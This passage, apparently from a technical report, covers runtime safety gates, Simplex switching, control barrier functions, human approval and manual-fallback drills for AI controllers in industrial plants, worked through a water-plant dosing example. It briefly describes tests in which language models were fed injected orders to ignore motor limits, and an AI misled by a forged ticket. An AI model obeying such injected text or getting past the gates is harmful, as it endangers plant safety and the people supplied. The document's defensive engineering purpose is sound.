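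The decision module leaves the advanced controller in charge only while the plant is in a recoverable state, meaning the simple controller could take over and keep the plant within its limits from then on. The module has to switch to the simple controller before the plant leaves the recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives a common way to set the margin for switching, which is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks.

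Suppose the caustic mixes in a basin that takes half an hour to fill at half flow. If the basin starts at the normal concentration and the pump runs at 30 litres an hour, the concentration rises each minute by at most about 0.07 times the normal level. A module that checks once a minute should therefore switch at 1.93 times normal instead of 2.

The Simplex guarantee does not depend on how the advanced controller works. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes. This helps a plant whose AI supplier may update the model without notice.

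In the best-known success of switching, the unverified controller was a human. In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, Auto GCAS, predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

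Auto GCAS is nevertheless fail-open. Its requirements forbid it to act if a supporting subsystem has failed, so the pilot's commands then go through unchecked. Its designers put doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. That ranking makes sense when the unverified controller is a trained pilot who is almost always awake, but if it is an AI that may have read a forged maintenance ticket, a fault in the checking equipment should give control to the simple controller.

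Designers also have to decide when the AI gets control back. If the AI regains control as soon as the plant is inside its limits, it may push the plant back to a limit, and the two controllers will keep alternating, which wears out the equipment. A latched design returns control only after a separate condition is met. The water plant could require two hours of normal readings and an operator's approval.

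*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex's guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision module run correctly. Malware that infects both of them and the complex controller defeats it. *S3A* (2012) puts the simple controller and decision module on a separate chip to guard against such attacks, citing Stuxnet, which reprogrammed the PLC itself. A plant that runs its decision module on the AI's server gets little of this protection.

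Verifying the backup in advance can also be hard. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that step. The system keeps the last backup plan that passed a check and follows it if the backup controller's next plan fails its check. In the paper's case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16s and sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

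### Control barrier functions

Correcting a command requires a rule for how much of it to allow, and control barrier functions supply one. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) developed a widely used form of the method in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* and simulated it on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

Engineers choose a function h of the plant's state x that measures the distance from danger, so that the safe states are those with

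**h(x) ≥ 0.**

The controller then has to choose inputs that satisfy

**dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)),**

where α is a function that equals zero at zero and increases with h. Far from the limit, h is large and the inequality lets it fall quickly. As h shrinks, the permitted speed of approach shrinks too, and at h = 0 the inequality forbids any further fall. If α(h) is simply a constant k times h, then h after time t is at least h(0) × e^(−kt), which never reaches zero. An older condition, dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, also keeps the plant safe, but Ames and colleagues consider it too restrictive. In the water plant it would forbid any rise in concentration, even from 1 to 1.1 times normal.

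To apply this to the basin, let c be the concentration in it and d the concentration in the incoming water, both as multiples of normal. At half flow the basin takes half an hour to fill, so c changes at a rate of (d − c)/0.5 per hour. The limit is twice normal, so h = 2 − c. With k = 4 per hour, the inequality simplifies to d ≤ 4 − c. Each unit of d requires 10 litres an hour at this flow.

| Concentration in the basin (c) | Highest incoming concentration (d) | Highest pump rate |
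|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 30 litres an hour |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | 25 litres an hour |
| 2 | 2 | 20 litres an hour |

If the AI keeps requesting 30 and no step limit applies, the filter allows it at first, then reduces the rate as the caustic builds up, so the concentration approaches twice normal without exceeding it. The steady limit of 20 would have ruled out 30 from the start. The barrier function gives the AI more freedom because it accounts for dilution in the basin.

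This freedom depends on frequent checks. If the filter rechecks every 15 minutes, it first reduces the pump rate when the concentration is 1.79, and the concentration stays below 2. If it rechecks every 30 minutes, the concentration reaches 2.26 before the filter acts. The filter therefore has to run in the PLC, or in another device that can change the pump rate between commands, rather than at the boundary, where it would act only when a command arrives.

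With several pumps or valves, the filter finds the safe inputs closest to the requested ones by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. Engineers can also adjust how early the filter intervenes. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) presents a version for industrial systems in which one parameter sets how early that happens, much as k does here.

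### When correcting is no longer fail-closed

A correcting filter can turn an obviously wrong request into a plausible command. Suppose a fault or an intruder makes the AI request 300 litres an hour while the pump is at 20. A gate that refuses leaves the pump at 20 and records that something is badly wrong. A filter that enforces only the envelope sends 22, the nearest permitted value. If the AI repeats its request, five corrections take the pump to 30, and each one looks normal on the operator's screen. Large corrections should therefore count as refusals and raise an alarm.

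Correction also makes the filter the source of the command. The AI's digital signature covers only the original command for 21, so the corrected command for 20 is unsigned. The filter therefore needs its own authority to write to the PLC, and the log needs to record both numbers.

Sometimes there is no safe command to send. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines when the safety condition and the equipment's limits conflict, leaving the optimisation problem with no solution. A similar conflict could occur at the water plant. If the pump is at 30 and the basin is at 1.8 times normal, the barrier function allows at most 22, but a step limit that applies in both directions allows nothing below 28. Software that silently drops a constraint to get an answer makes the same mistake as an agent that rewrites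 its own problem. Hobbs and colleagues advise having a backup controller for when the filter finds no solution.

A safety filter that always finds a solution can still leave the plant in an unwanted state. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how such filters can make a system settle at the wrong point, cycle endlessly or drift without bound.

A correcting filter therefore remains fail-closed only if it refuses the command or hands over to the backup when a reading is missing or the problem has no solution. For an AI that changes a setpoint every 15 minutes, refusal is usually better than correction, because the plant loses little by waiting for the next request. Correction makes more sense inside fast control loops, where the controller must send a command every fraction of a second.

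### When the model or the sensor is wrong

All of these checks rely on measurements. If the flow meter sticks at its normal reading while the real flow halves, the gate calculates that 30 litres an hour gives 1.5 times the normal concentration, when the true figure is 3 times. The concentration limit, simulation and barrier function checks all give wrong results because they use the same reading. Falsified readings defeated a gate in the same way in Xia's simulated power network.

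Engineers can handle small errors by designing for the worst case. If they know that the true flow may be up to 10% below the reading, they can lower the steady limit at half flow from 20 to 18 litres an hour. Robust versions of the barrier method apply this approach systematically by requiring the inequality to hold for every disturbance within a stated bound. Wabersich and colleagues' safety guarantee also assumes this kind of bound. A stuck meter is an error of 100%, far outside any bound that would still let the AI do useful work.

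Larger errors have to be detected. Hobbs and colleagues describe monitors that look for stale signals, implausible values and components that have stopped sending a regular "heartbeat". A stuck meter can pass all three tests, so the gate also needs to compare the meter's reading with an independent measurement, such as how fast the treated-water tank fills. It can also compare the predicted effect of each accepted command with later readings from the pH probe. If the two disagree, the gate should treat the state of the plant as unknown and refuse further increases.

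A model can also be accurate for a healthy plant and wrong for a damaged one. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that a digital twin, a detailed simulation that copies the plant's current state, can test commands only against faults that engineers have already modelled. Long predictions are also less reliable because small errors grow over time, so a gate that simulates two hours ahead needs a wider margin than one that simulates ten minutes.

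A physical model can't answer every question about a command. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue that no single layer of checks can make an AI agent safe, because the necessary information arrives at different times. Software can compare a plan with the user's wishes before reading any sensor, but it can check whether conditions are suitable only after reading the sensors, and whether the motion is safe only while it is happening. As supporting evidence they cite a benchmark on which none of 16 popular agents had a safety score above 60%, though they say this does not prove their argument. Their claim that exactly three layers are necessary depends on how they define safety. The narrower point that one layer isn't enough holds for the water plant, because the gate can calculate the concentration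 but can't check whether anybody wanted the change.

### Tests of language models behind coded checks

A safety rule can go in a language model's instructions or in code that the model can't bypass. In *APEXA*, Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues (September 2026) compared the two at the Advanced Photon Source, where their system analyses X-ray data and can move motors. They wrote 50 requests that the system should refuse, such as moving a motor past its limit, running it too fast or obeying an injected order to ignore all limits. They gave each request, with a simulated motor controller, to four language models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and smaller GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

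When the safety rules were only in the models' instructions, 15 of the 200 trials produced a dangerous command, and every model failed at least once. No trial produced one when the server enforced the rules with five checks, which covered the permitted range, the limit switches, the size of the move, the speed and the duration of continuous motion.

The zero follows from the design, as Tripathi and colleagues say, because the code blocks any move past the limit, whoever requests it. The 15 failures are more informative, although they come from a single pass through the requests. Nine were very large single moves and four were targets out of range. To judge the size of a move, a model must compare the target with the motor's current position, which may be harder than recalling a fixed number. The test contained no legitimate requests, so it did not measure how often the checks would block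 useful work.

The October 2026 experiment by Joo and Kim used real equipment. The safety layer refused many of the agents' commands, but the agents still brought the air's dew point into its target band in all eight runs that had one, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. They brought the temperature into its band in four of six runs, after about an hour. In the other two, the chamber was still warm from other researchers' daytime work.

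The layer did not predict how a command would affect the air, so the results are stronger evidence for cumulative and step limits than for simulation. The test software restored the original setpoint after every run, and nobody introduced a fault or an attack, so the tests were much less demanding than a plant in trouble would be.

In a third experiment, *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, June 2026) used language models to recover from faults in two simulated process units, a set of connected mixing tanks and a cooled chemical reactor. The software gave the model a description of the fault, and the model proposed valve and pump commands or new setpoints. A digital twin simulated each proposal, and ordinary code accepted it only if the unit recovered in time without violating an interlock or leaving its operating limits. After each rejection, the model received the reason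 and could try again. On the reactor, it had five retries before a fixed fallback took over.

| Simulated unit | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing tanks, five kinds of fault | 50 of 50 runs | 41 of 50 runs |
| Reactor, three kinds of fault | 28 of 30 runs | 23 of 30 runs |

(The published totals for the tanks, 60 and 51 out of 60, appear to include ten runs without a fault.)

The two models differed most when the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed. GPT-4.1-mini recovered in all ten runs, typically after about two rejected proposals, while GPT-4o-mini recovered in four. In most of its failures, GPT-4o-mini kept proposing inadequate plans, which the validator correctly rejected until the retries ran out. Vyas and colleagues counted a reactor run that ended in the fallback as a failure, even if the reactor kept operating.

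Both models are old and lightweight, so current ones would probably need fewer retries, but a better model would not fix a flaw in the twin. Because the twin was assumed to match the plant, the experiment provides little evidence of how often such a validator would approve a harmful command in a real factory. Runs took 33 to 52 seconds on average, which is fast enough for a caustic dose but far too slow to respond to a short circuit.

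### AI that already writes setpoints

Since around 1980, refineries have let software choose setpoints through model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly simulates the next minutes or hours and picks the best inputs within set limits. If the optimiser stops responding, the plant's control system typically returns to its ordinary control loops. Engineers call this "shedding", and it works much like Simplex.

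Data-centre cooling was an early use of machine learning to control physical equipment. In 2018, Google and its AI subsidiary DeepMind announced that an AI was directly controlling the cooling in several Google data centres. Every five minutes, a cloud system read thousands of sensors, predicted the energy use of different combinations of actions and chose the one that would use the least energy within its safety constraints. The local control system then checked the chosen actions against its own constraints before carrying them out. The AI also discarded actions when its predictions were too uncertain, and engineers limited it to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle.

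Operators could leave AI control at any time and return to the site's ordinary rules. Google reported average energy savings of around 30% in the system's first months. Errors in cooling are less dangerous than errors in caustic dosing, because a hall full of servers takes some minutes to overheat and cooling doesn't affect drinking water.

Chemical plants have moved more slowly. ENEOS routinely uses its algorithm to run the distillation column, with fallback procedures, but Borouge ran its agent as a pilot project and Evonik is still planning closed-loop control.

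## Human approval and the ability to run without the AI

Many plants have an operator judge whether a change in the caustic dose makes sense that day, because no gate can check this. The operator either carries out the AI's advice or approves its commands. If the operator refuses or the AI fails, the plant has to run without the AI.

Official guidance relies heavily on this operator. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that "humans are responsible for functional safety", and they advise against letting language models make safety decisions because the models can produce plausible but false information. They also want operators to be able to return every AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds set in advance for disabling the AI when it performs badly. Their guidance is voluntary. NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American power grids, took a similar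 position in a 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, which leaves the final decision to the operator.

A final say protects the plant only if the operator can recognise a bad proposal and stop it.

### When an approval is a real check

Human approval works only if the operator has time to decide, has information that doesn't come from the AI, has the authority to refuse, and sometimes does refuse.

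The time needed for human approval is the easiest requirement to calculate. The water plant's AI sends a proposal every 15 minutes, or 32 in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator spends 96 minutes of the shift on checks. If the AI controlled ten pumps and sent proposals at the same rate for each, the checks for one eight-hour shift would take 16 hours. The operator would then glance at each proposal for a few seconds, even if the written procedure required a full check.

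A slow check also conflicts with the gate's time limit. The gate refuses any command more than 60 seconds old, so a command that waits three minutes for approval will always expire. Raising the limit to ten minutes would let delayed commands through. A better arrangement is for the operator to approve a particular value for a short period, say five minutes, during which the AI can issue a fresh command with that value. The gate makes its own checks last, using current readings. If the operator doesn't answer, the request lapses, because treating silence as consent would make the system fail-open.

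Independent information is harder to provide. Suppose the pH probe has drifted and reads 7.4 when the water is at 8.8. The AI proposes more caustic, and the operator sees 7.4 on the SCADA screen and approves. Even a careful operator adds no protection here, because the operator and the AI rely on the same probe. A technician with a handheld meter and a water sample could catch the error. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training staff to validate AI output in this way, with other sensors or their own senses. An explanation from the AI can't replace such a check because it may rest on the same false reading, and the agencies consider it an open question whether tools for explaining AI decisions are adequate for OT.

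Operators may have the formal authority to refuse but find it too hard to use. If approving takes one click and refusing takes a written justification, a tired operator will probably approve. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they had little control over. An operator who is formally responsible but has no time, no second probe and no easy way to refuse is in that position.

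A plant can measure whether operators refuse bad proposals by mixing in test proposals that are known to be wrong, and having the gate discard any that the operators approve. The approval log alone is not enough, because 1,000 approvals with no refusals may mean that the AI was right every time or that operators approved without checking. A precise estimate requires many tests. An operator who catches 20 out of 20 could still be missing up to 14% of bad proposals, at the 95% confidence level.

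Human approval becomes a weaker check as the AI makes fewer errors. If one proposal in 100 is wrong, the water plant's operators see about one bad proposal a day. If one in 10,000 is wrong, they see one every 104 days, and with four crews sharing the shifts, each operator sees one less than once a year. Few people stay alert for that long. The plant is still safer overall. Even if the operators went from catching 80% of errors to catching none, a hundredfold drop in the AI's errors would mean that only a twentieth as many reached the pump. But the plant's owner could no longer count the approval as a separate layer of protection.

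### Experiments with wrong advice

Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for people's tendency to follow a machine's advice over other evidence. The classic experiments on it predate large language models.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simplified flight simulator. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. When the aid missed an event, these students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. Students also followed the aid's wrong recommendations when fully reliable instruments contradicted them.

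Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) used a task closer to plant work in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 24 participants ran a simulated process control system with an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The software recorded which readings each person looked at before accepting a diagnosis. Participants generally checked too little to verify the aid's advice, and those who followed a false diagnosis had checked especially poorly. Participants who had seen the aid fail during training checked more, though the training didn't eliminate the problem.

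Correct advice also helps operators. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids that took over different amounts of the work. Participants with an aid performed better and reported less workload than those who worked by hand. However, those with the most automated aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control, and automation bias appeared with all three aids. A second experiment suggested three reasons people follow wrong advice: some don't check the readings that contradict it, some see those readings but discount them, and some look at the readings without taking them in.

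Plant designers can't rely on putting a second pH probe on the operator's screen, because the operator may look at it without registering the number. The gate should compare the two probes, since it will do so the same way every time. The operator should concentrate on checks the gate can't make, such as whether the maintenance ticket the AI cites is genuine.

What the AI displays also affects how well operators cope when it fails. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* and found that more automation improved routine performance and reduced workload, but people coped worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information to selecting actions. At the water plant, the message "pH likely to fall below 7.5 by noon" is therefore safer than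 "set 24", which selects an action.

None of these experiments gives an error rate for a control room in 2026. Experienced plant operators know their process far better than a student knows a simulator, and they have more to lose. But they also work nights and may see thousands of proposals a year. A language model can also support a wrong proposal with a fluent argument, which the aids in these experiments could not do.

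### Advice that works as a command

If operators accept nearly all of the AI's advice, the AI is in effect setting the pump rate and the operator only adds a delay. The share of wrong proposals that operators accept is the figure to monitor. The overall acceptance rate is a poor measure of their review, because a careful operator with a good AI will also accept almost everything.

A plant in this state may be less protected than one that lets the AI write to the pump, because values an operator types into SCADA skip the gate. The company may have chosen to have the AI advise rather than control the pump because that seemed more cautious.

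One remedy is to send accepted advice through the gate, so that the operator's click produces a command that the gate handles like any other. This requires a command path into the plant, which a data diode rules out. If the plant has a diode, engineers can instead program the SCADA system to apply the gate's step and pH checks to routine values that operators type in, and provide a separate, logged override for emergencies.

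CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest handling advisory AI's recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. This works for a maintenance schedule, where a few days of review do no harm, but it's too slow for a dose that changes every 15 minutes. The agencies also want AI decisions logged under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. If the log shows each proposal beside the operator's subsequent action, a supervisor can see whether the two ever differ.

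### Approving an action, a plan or an envelope

A person doesn't have to approve every action. Zhang and colleagues compare several ways for people to supervise a grid agent, each suited to a different pace. Three of them have close equivalents at the water plant.

| What the person approves | Water plant example | Pace on the grid | What the person can catch | What may slip through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
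| Each action | "Set 22" | Hours to days | A value that looks odd | A harmful series of reasonable steps, or anything at all once approval becomes a habit |
| A plan | Six changes to follow the morning's demand | Minutes to hours | A wrong assumption, such as a bad demand forecast | A change in conditions after the approval |
| An envelope | 10 to 30 litres an hour, in steps of 2 | Seconds to minutes | Limits that are too wide | Any poor choice inside the limits |

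Approving a whole plan, instead of each change separately, lets the operator see where the changes are heading. The approval needs a condition, for example that the water flow stays within 10% of the forecast. If the condition is no longer met, the rest of the plan lapses and the AI has to submit a new one.

Approving an envelope comes closest to meeting the conditions for a real check. Engineers have weeks to set the limits during the day, can consult their own measurements, and can say no without stopping anything. But nobody reviews individual commands, so the plant depends on the gate, the process checks and an alarm when something leaves the expected range.

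Zhang and colleagues choose between these options by asking how much information the decision needs from different parts of the system, how hard a mistake is to undo, and how long people have to react. By those criteria, small changes to the caustic dose suit an envelope, while a switch to a different river intake calls for an approved plan because it changes the water's chemistry.

They also want engineers to treat an agent's autonomy like the settings of a protection relay. Engineers would set it from evidence and validate it again whenever the agent's memory or tools change, because the changed agent is no longer the one they tested. Evidence for more autonomy should come from rare operating conditions. By the same reasoning, a plant should repeat its tests when the supplier replaces the model.

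### Can people keep pace with a faster grid?

Zhang and colleagues also argue that dispatchers are becoming the bottleneck. As wind and solar power grow, dispatchers have to revise their plans more often, coordinate more parties and handle more cases where no plan satisfies every constraint. The work grows with the size of the system, but the number of licensed dispatchers can't grow in proportion. If plans change every 15 minutes, a dispatcher who must digest all of the agent's output and act on it has to do so within that time. Zhang and colleagues therefore consider an agent that only advises insufficient for this task and would have the dispatcher approve selected stages.

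Grids already automate whatever is too fast for people, such as opening a breaker during a short circuit. Zhang and colleagues would also keep agents out of these control loops, because they need predictable behaviour that engineers can test. They see the value of agents in decisions that take minutes to days, which people make now. The disagreement is therefore about decisions due within minutes, for which a person can approve a plan or a set of operating limits ahead of time.

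*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from Texas's grid operator ERCOT, describes speed and accuracy as critical in real-time operations and proposes machine-learning systems that give human operators recommendations so they can decide faster. This keeps the human in charge but may make their judgment less independent of the AI, because a dispatcher who is faster thanks to the AI's summary has probably looked at less of the underlying data.

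Speed is also a reason to keep people involved. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. People also have to take over when the AI fails, and CIGRÉ, an international association of power-system engineers, warned in a brochure completed in 2024 that reducing human oversight can leave them with a poorer understanding of how AI-driven outcomes affect operations.

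The case for agents is a convincing argument against requiring people to approve every action on a busy grid, but a much weaker one for removing people altogether. It rests on reasoning about workload and includes no measurements of dispatchers at work.

### Taking over when the AI stops

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the takeover problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, including stepping in when the automation fails. Skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may take over with skills closer to a beginner's. At that moment, the process is usually behaving abnormally and takes more skill than normal to control.

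Zhang and colleagues point out that staff gradually lose their skill at taking over while an agent runs without incident, and that none of the agent's own performance measures reveals this loss. For the two highest of their levels of autonomy, they require periodic "unplug-the-agent" drills, which withdraw the agent and measure whether the staff on duty can take over within the original time scale. Grid operators already hold similar drills for equipment failures.

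At the water plant, a supervisor could switch off the AI without warning the operator, while a colleague stands by and the SIS remains active. The supervisor would record how long the operator takes to notice, how long they take to make the first correct change, and how far the pH strays in the meantime. The pass mark depends on how quickly the process would go outside its limits. If the pH would leave its permitted band after two hours without adjustment, an operator who needs three hours has failed, even if the final dose is right. Hard cases such as storms need a simulator, because nobody would want to switch off the AI during a real one.

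The staff also need to know when to stop using the AI outside a drill. The plant could do so after three refused commands in an hour, or when the AI's pH forecast is wrong by more than 0.3 twice in a row. If these limits are written down beforehand, the night shift won't have to argue about whether the AI is failing.

Some of the preparation for running without the AI belongs in the purchase contract. CISA and ASD's ACSC tell owners to ask whether a product can run on site without constant access to the supplier's cloud, and to specify when its AI features can be disabled, with the operator controlling whether they are on. They also want safety and incident response procedures to cover how staff bypass or replace a failed AI.

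### Isolation plans

An attack on the office network may force a plant to cut every connection across the IT/OT boundary and lose access to the AI. In January 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made an isolation plan one of its principles for connecting OT, and US guidance this year also recommends that infrastructure operators plan for isolation.

Disconnecting is difficult because of dependencies that nobody has listed. When the water plant disconnects, it loses the AI and the demand forecast, as expected. It may also lose the server that sets the gate's clock, the system that orders caustic, and, if the office runs it, the login service that operators use for SCADA. Shared logins also give attackers a way in. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that 31% of incidents in a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company,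 involved compromised credentials shared between IT and OT. A useful plan lists the connections to cut, their order, and the person on each shift who may order the disconnection. It also provides for on-site copies of the control logic, which the Polish heat plant used to recover in December 2025.

John Strand, who owns Black Hills Information Security, thinks advice of this kind underestimates the difficulties of old equipment. In The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026), he says some systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. This is a good reason to test disconnection on a quiet day, one link at a time. It also means some plants will have to keep a connection open and guard it, because they can't run without it.

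### How many plants could run by hand

Losing the AI is the mildest of several losses, and each further one puts more of the work on people.

| What the plant loses | What still controls the caustic pump | What the staff have to do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | PLC and SCADA | Choose the setpoints |
| All links to the office | PLC and SCADA | Also manage without forecasts, ordering and shared logins |
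| SCADA | PLC, on its last settings | Read the instruments and change settings at the pump |
| The PLC | Nothing, though the SIS can still stop the pump | Run the pump by hand and test the water with portable meters |

*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 report by the industry group OT Cyber Coalition, argues that keeping infrastructure running through disruption should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. It cites a widely quoted finding, relevant to the lower half of this table, that only 15% of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours.

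In the annual industrial security survey that SANS (2026) presented on 10 November, 696 practitioners were asked whether their critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours, without centralised control by SCADA or its in-plant equivalent (Zorz, 2026). While 15% said they were fully capable, 34% said partially and 40% didn't know, so the result doesn't show that the other 85% of plants would stop. The survey also didn't cover losing only the AI. Many more plants could presumably survive that, because SCADA and the PLCs would still be running.

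The respondents judged their own organisations, and Hinton notes that seven security vendors, several of which sell tools for monitoring industrial networks, sponsored the survey. Still, people have little reason to exaggerate by answering "don't know".

Forty-eight hours may also be too short a test. Hinton reports that the facility or system was down for eight to 30 days in 31% of the ransomware incidents in the survey, and for one to three months in another 11%. A plant that can run by hand for only two days could get through a brief outage, but would run out of staff or supplies long before outages this long ended.

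Senior executives were far more confident. In a separate SANS survey, all who answered expected production to continue if the company's IT were completely compromised, 38% of them indefinitely on isolated control systems and 62% temporarily on manual controls. Losing IT is less severe than losing SCADA, so both groups could be right. But SANS doesn't disclose how many executives answered, and only 14% of them reported routine technical testing. Their incident drills required enterprise IT security staff in 83% of cases, but required plant managers and frontline operators, who would operate the manual controls, in only 58%.

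Earlier surveys don't establish whether plants are getting better or worse at this. In 2023, SANS found that 56% had documented and exercised a plan for running in a reduced or manual capacity during an incident. That is much less demanding than two days of safe production by hand, so the difference between 56% and 15% isn't a trend. Christopher (2025), in *State of ICS/OT Security 2025*, found that only a third of organisations tested or simulated the recovery of their OT and that 16% had never formally tested their resilience plans, the same share as in the 2026 survey.

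Organisations that considered themselves fully prepared in Christopher's survey were 66% more likely to include field technicians in their exercises. These exercises may have improved their readiness, or well-run companies may simply be more likely both to be prepared and to include technicians. Who takes part matters either way, because 68% of respondents in 2026 said that losing one or two key people would delay their response or put it at severe risk. A takeover drill led by the plant's most experienced operator is poor evidence of how a weekend night shift would manage without that person.

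## What safety integrity levels demand

If the gate passes a bad dose and the operator misses it, the water plant still has its safety instrumented system (SIS), which cuts power to the caustic pump when the pH is too high. Engineers call an automatic shutdown like this a trip. A trip can fail too, and a safety integrity level (SIL) limits how often it may.

Two standards govern safety integrity levels. IEC 61508, which dates from 1998, covers safety electronics in all industries, and manufacturers use it to certify their products. IEC 61511 adapts it for companies that design and own process plants.

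A SIL applies to one safety function, from the sensor to the device that stops the process. It does not apply to the SIS as a whole, as Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. One cabinet at the water plant could run a SIL 2 trip for high pH and a SIL 1 trip for an overfull tank. Manufacturers sell controllers with SIL certificates, but a certified controller does not provide a SIL 2 trip if the probe wired to it is badly placed.

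### Rare and frequent demands

A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. The standards use one measure of dependability for functions that face up to about one demand a year and another for those that face more.

| SIL | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
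| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

A SIL 2 trip that is rarely called on may therefore fail on at most one demand in 100. SIL 4 is common in railway signalling but rare in process plants. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), which reproduces the first edition of IEC 61511, tells plants to avoid SIL 4 where they reasonably can, because it is so hard to achieve and maintain.

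### The failure probability of a single channel

On most days a trip does nothing, so a fault in it can stay hidden until somebody tests it or needs it. Let λ be the rate of these hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. Just after a test, the trip works. At a time t later, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The probability climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λT and drops back to zero at the next test. Its average, the probability of failure on demand (PFD), is therefore

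**PFD ≈ λT/2.**

Suppose the whole pH trip, including probe, logic and power cut-off, has λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour, and technicians test it once a year, or every 8,760 hours. The PFD is 0.0044, which is within the SIL 2 band and means the trip fails on about one demand in 230.

The formula assumes that repairs take no time and that each test finds every hidden fault, but real tests miss some. For example, a technician who feeds a simulated signal into the logic without dipping the probe in a test solution has not tested the probe. If the yearly test misses 10% of the faults and nobody replaces the equipment for ten years, the average PFD over that time almost doubles, to 0.0083.

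Testing matters much less when demands are frequent. If the pump overdosed every day, the process would need the trip within a day of its failing, long before the yearly test, and nearly every dangerous failure would end in an accident. The relevant figure is then λ itself, which at 10⁻⁶ per hour falls in the SIL 1 band. The same equipment can therefore meet the SIL 2 figure when the process seldom needs it, but only the SIL 1 figure when demands are daily.

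### What an AI does to the calculation

Lundteigen calculates the accident rate by multiplying the demand rate by the PFD. Suppose that before the water plant had an AI, it needed its pH trip once every ten years, and that its owner tolerates at most one harmful overdose in 2,000 years, or 0.0005 a year. With a PFD of 0.0044, the expected rate is 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.00044 overdoses a year, just within the limit.

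Now the AI starts changing the dose, and demands rise to one a year. The accident rate becomes 0.0044 a year, about nine times the limit, although the trip has not changed. To get back within the limit by improving the trip alone, the owner would need a PFD of 0.0005, which raises the requirement from SIL 2 to SIL 3. Testing the existing trip every 1,000 hours, or about every six weeks, would achieve that PFD, but the trip would still have to meet the stricter design rules for SIL 3.

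Even a good AI can increase the demand rate. If it changes the dose every 15 minutes, it makes about 35,000 changes a year, and only one has to end in a demand. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, puts the typical accuracy target for AI models at 80 to 99%, far short of what the SIL bands require. At 99% accuracy, the AI would choose about 350 wrong doses a year. The comparison is loose, because most wrong doses are harmless and an accuracy score is not an accident rate. The AI could also lower the demand rate if it doses more steadily than the operators did. The owner can't know which will happen until the plant has run for years, so the cautious course is to assume an increase.

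A gate can make up the difference if it stops nine out of ten of the doses that would otherwise trip the pump. Engineers calculate this with layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of the initial fault by each layer's probability of failing to stop it. The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently.

| Situation | Demands on the trip per year | Harmful overdoses per year | Compared with the limit |
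|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.9 times |
| AI, no working gate | 1 | 0.0044 | 8.8 times |
| AI, independent gate that stops 90% | 0.1 | 0.00044 | 0.9 times |
| AI, gate blind to half of the bad doses | 0.55 | 0.0024 | 4.8 times |

In the last row, half of the AI's dangerous doses come from a drifting pH probe that the gate also reads. The gate lets those doses through and stops 90% of the rest.

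A fault that also affects the trip is much worse. Suppose that one in 100 dangerous doses comes from a cause that keeps both the gate and the trip from detecting it, such as a badly mixed test solution that a technician used to calibrate every probe on the same morning. That alone produces 0.01 harmful overdoses a year, 20 times the limit. The gate's tenfold reduction can therefore be counted only if the gate is independent of both the AI and the trip.

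### How much credit an ordinary control system can have

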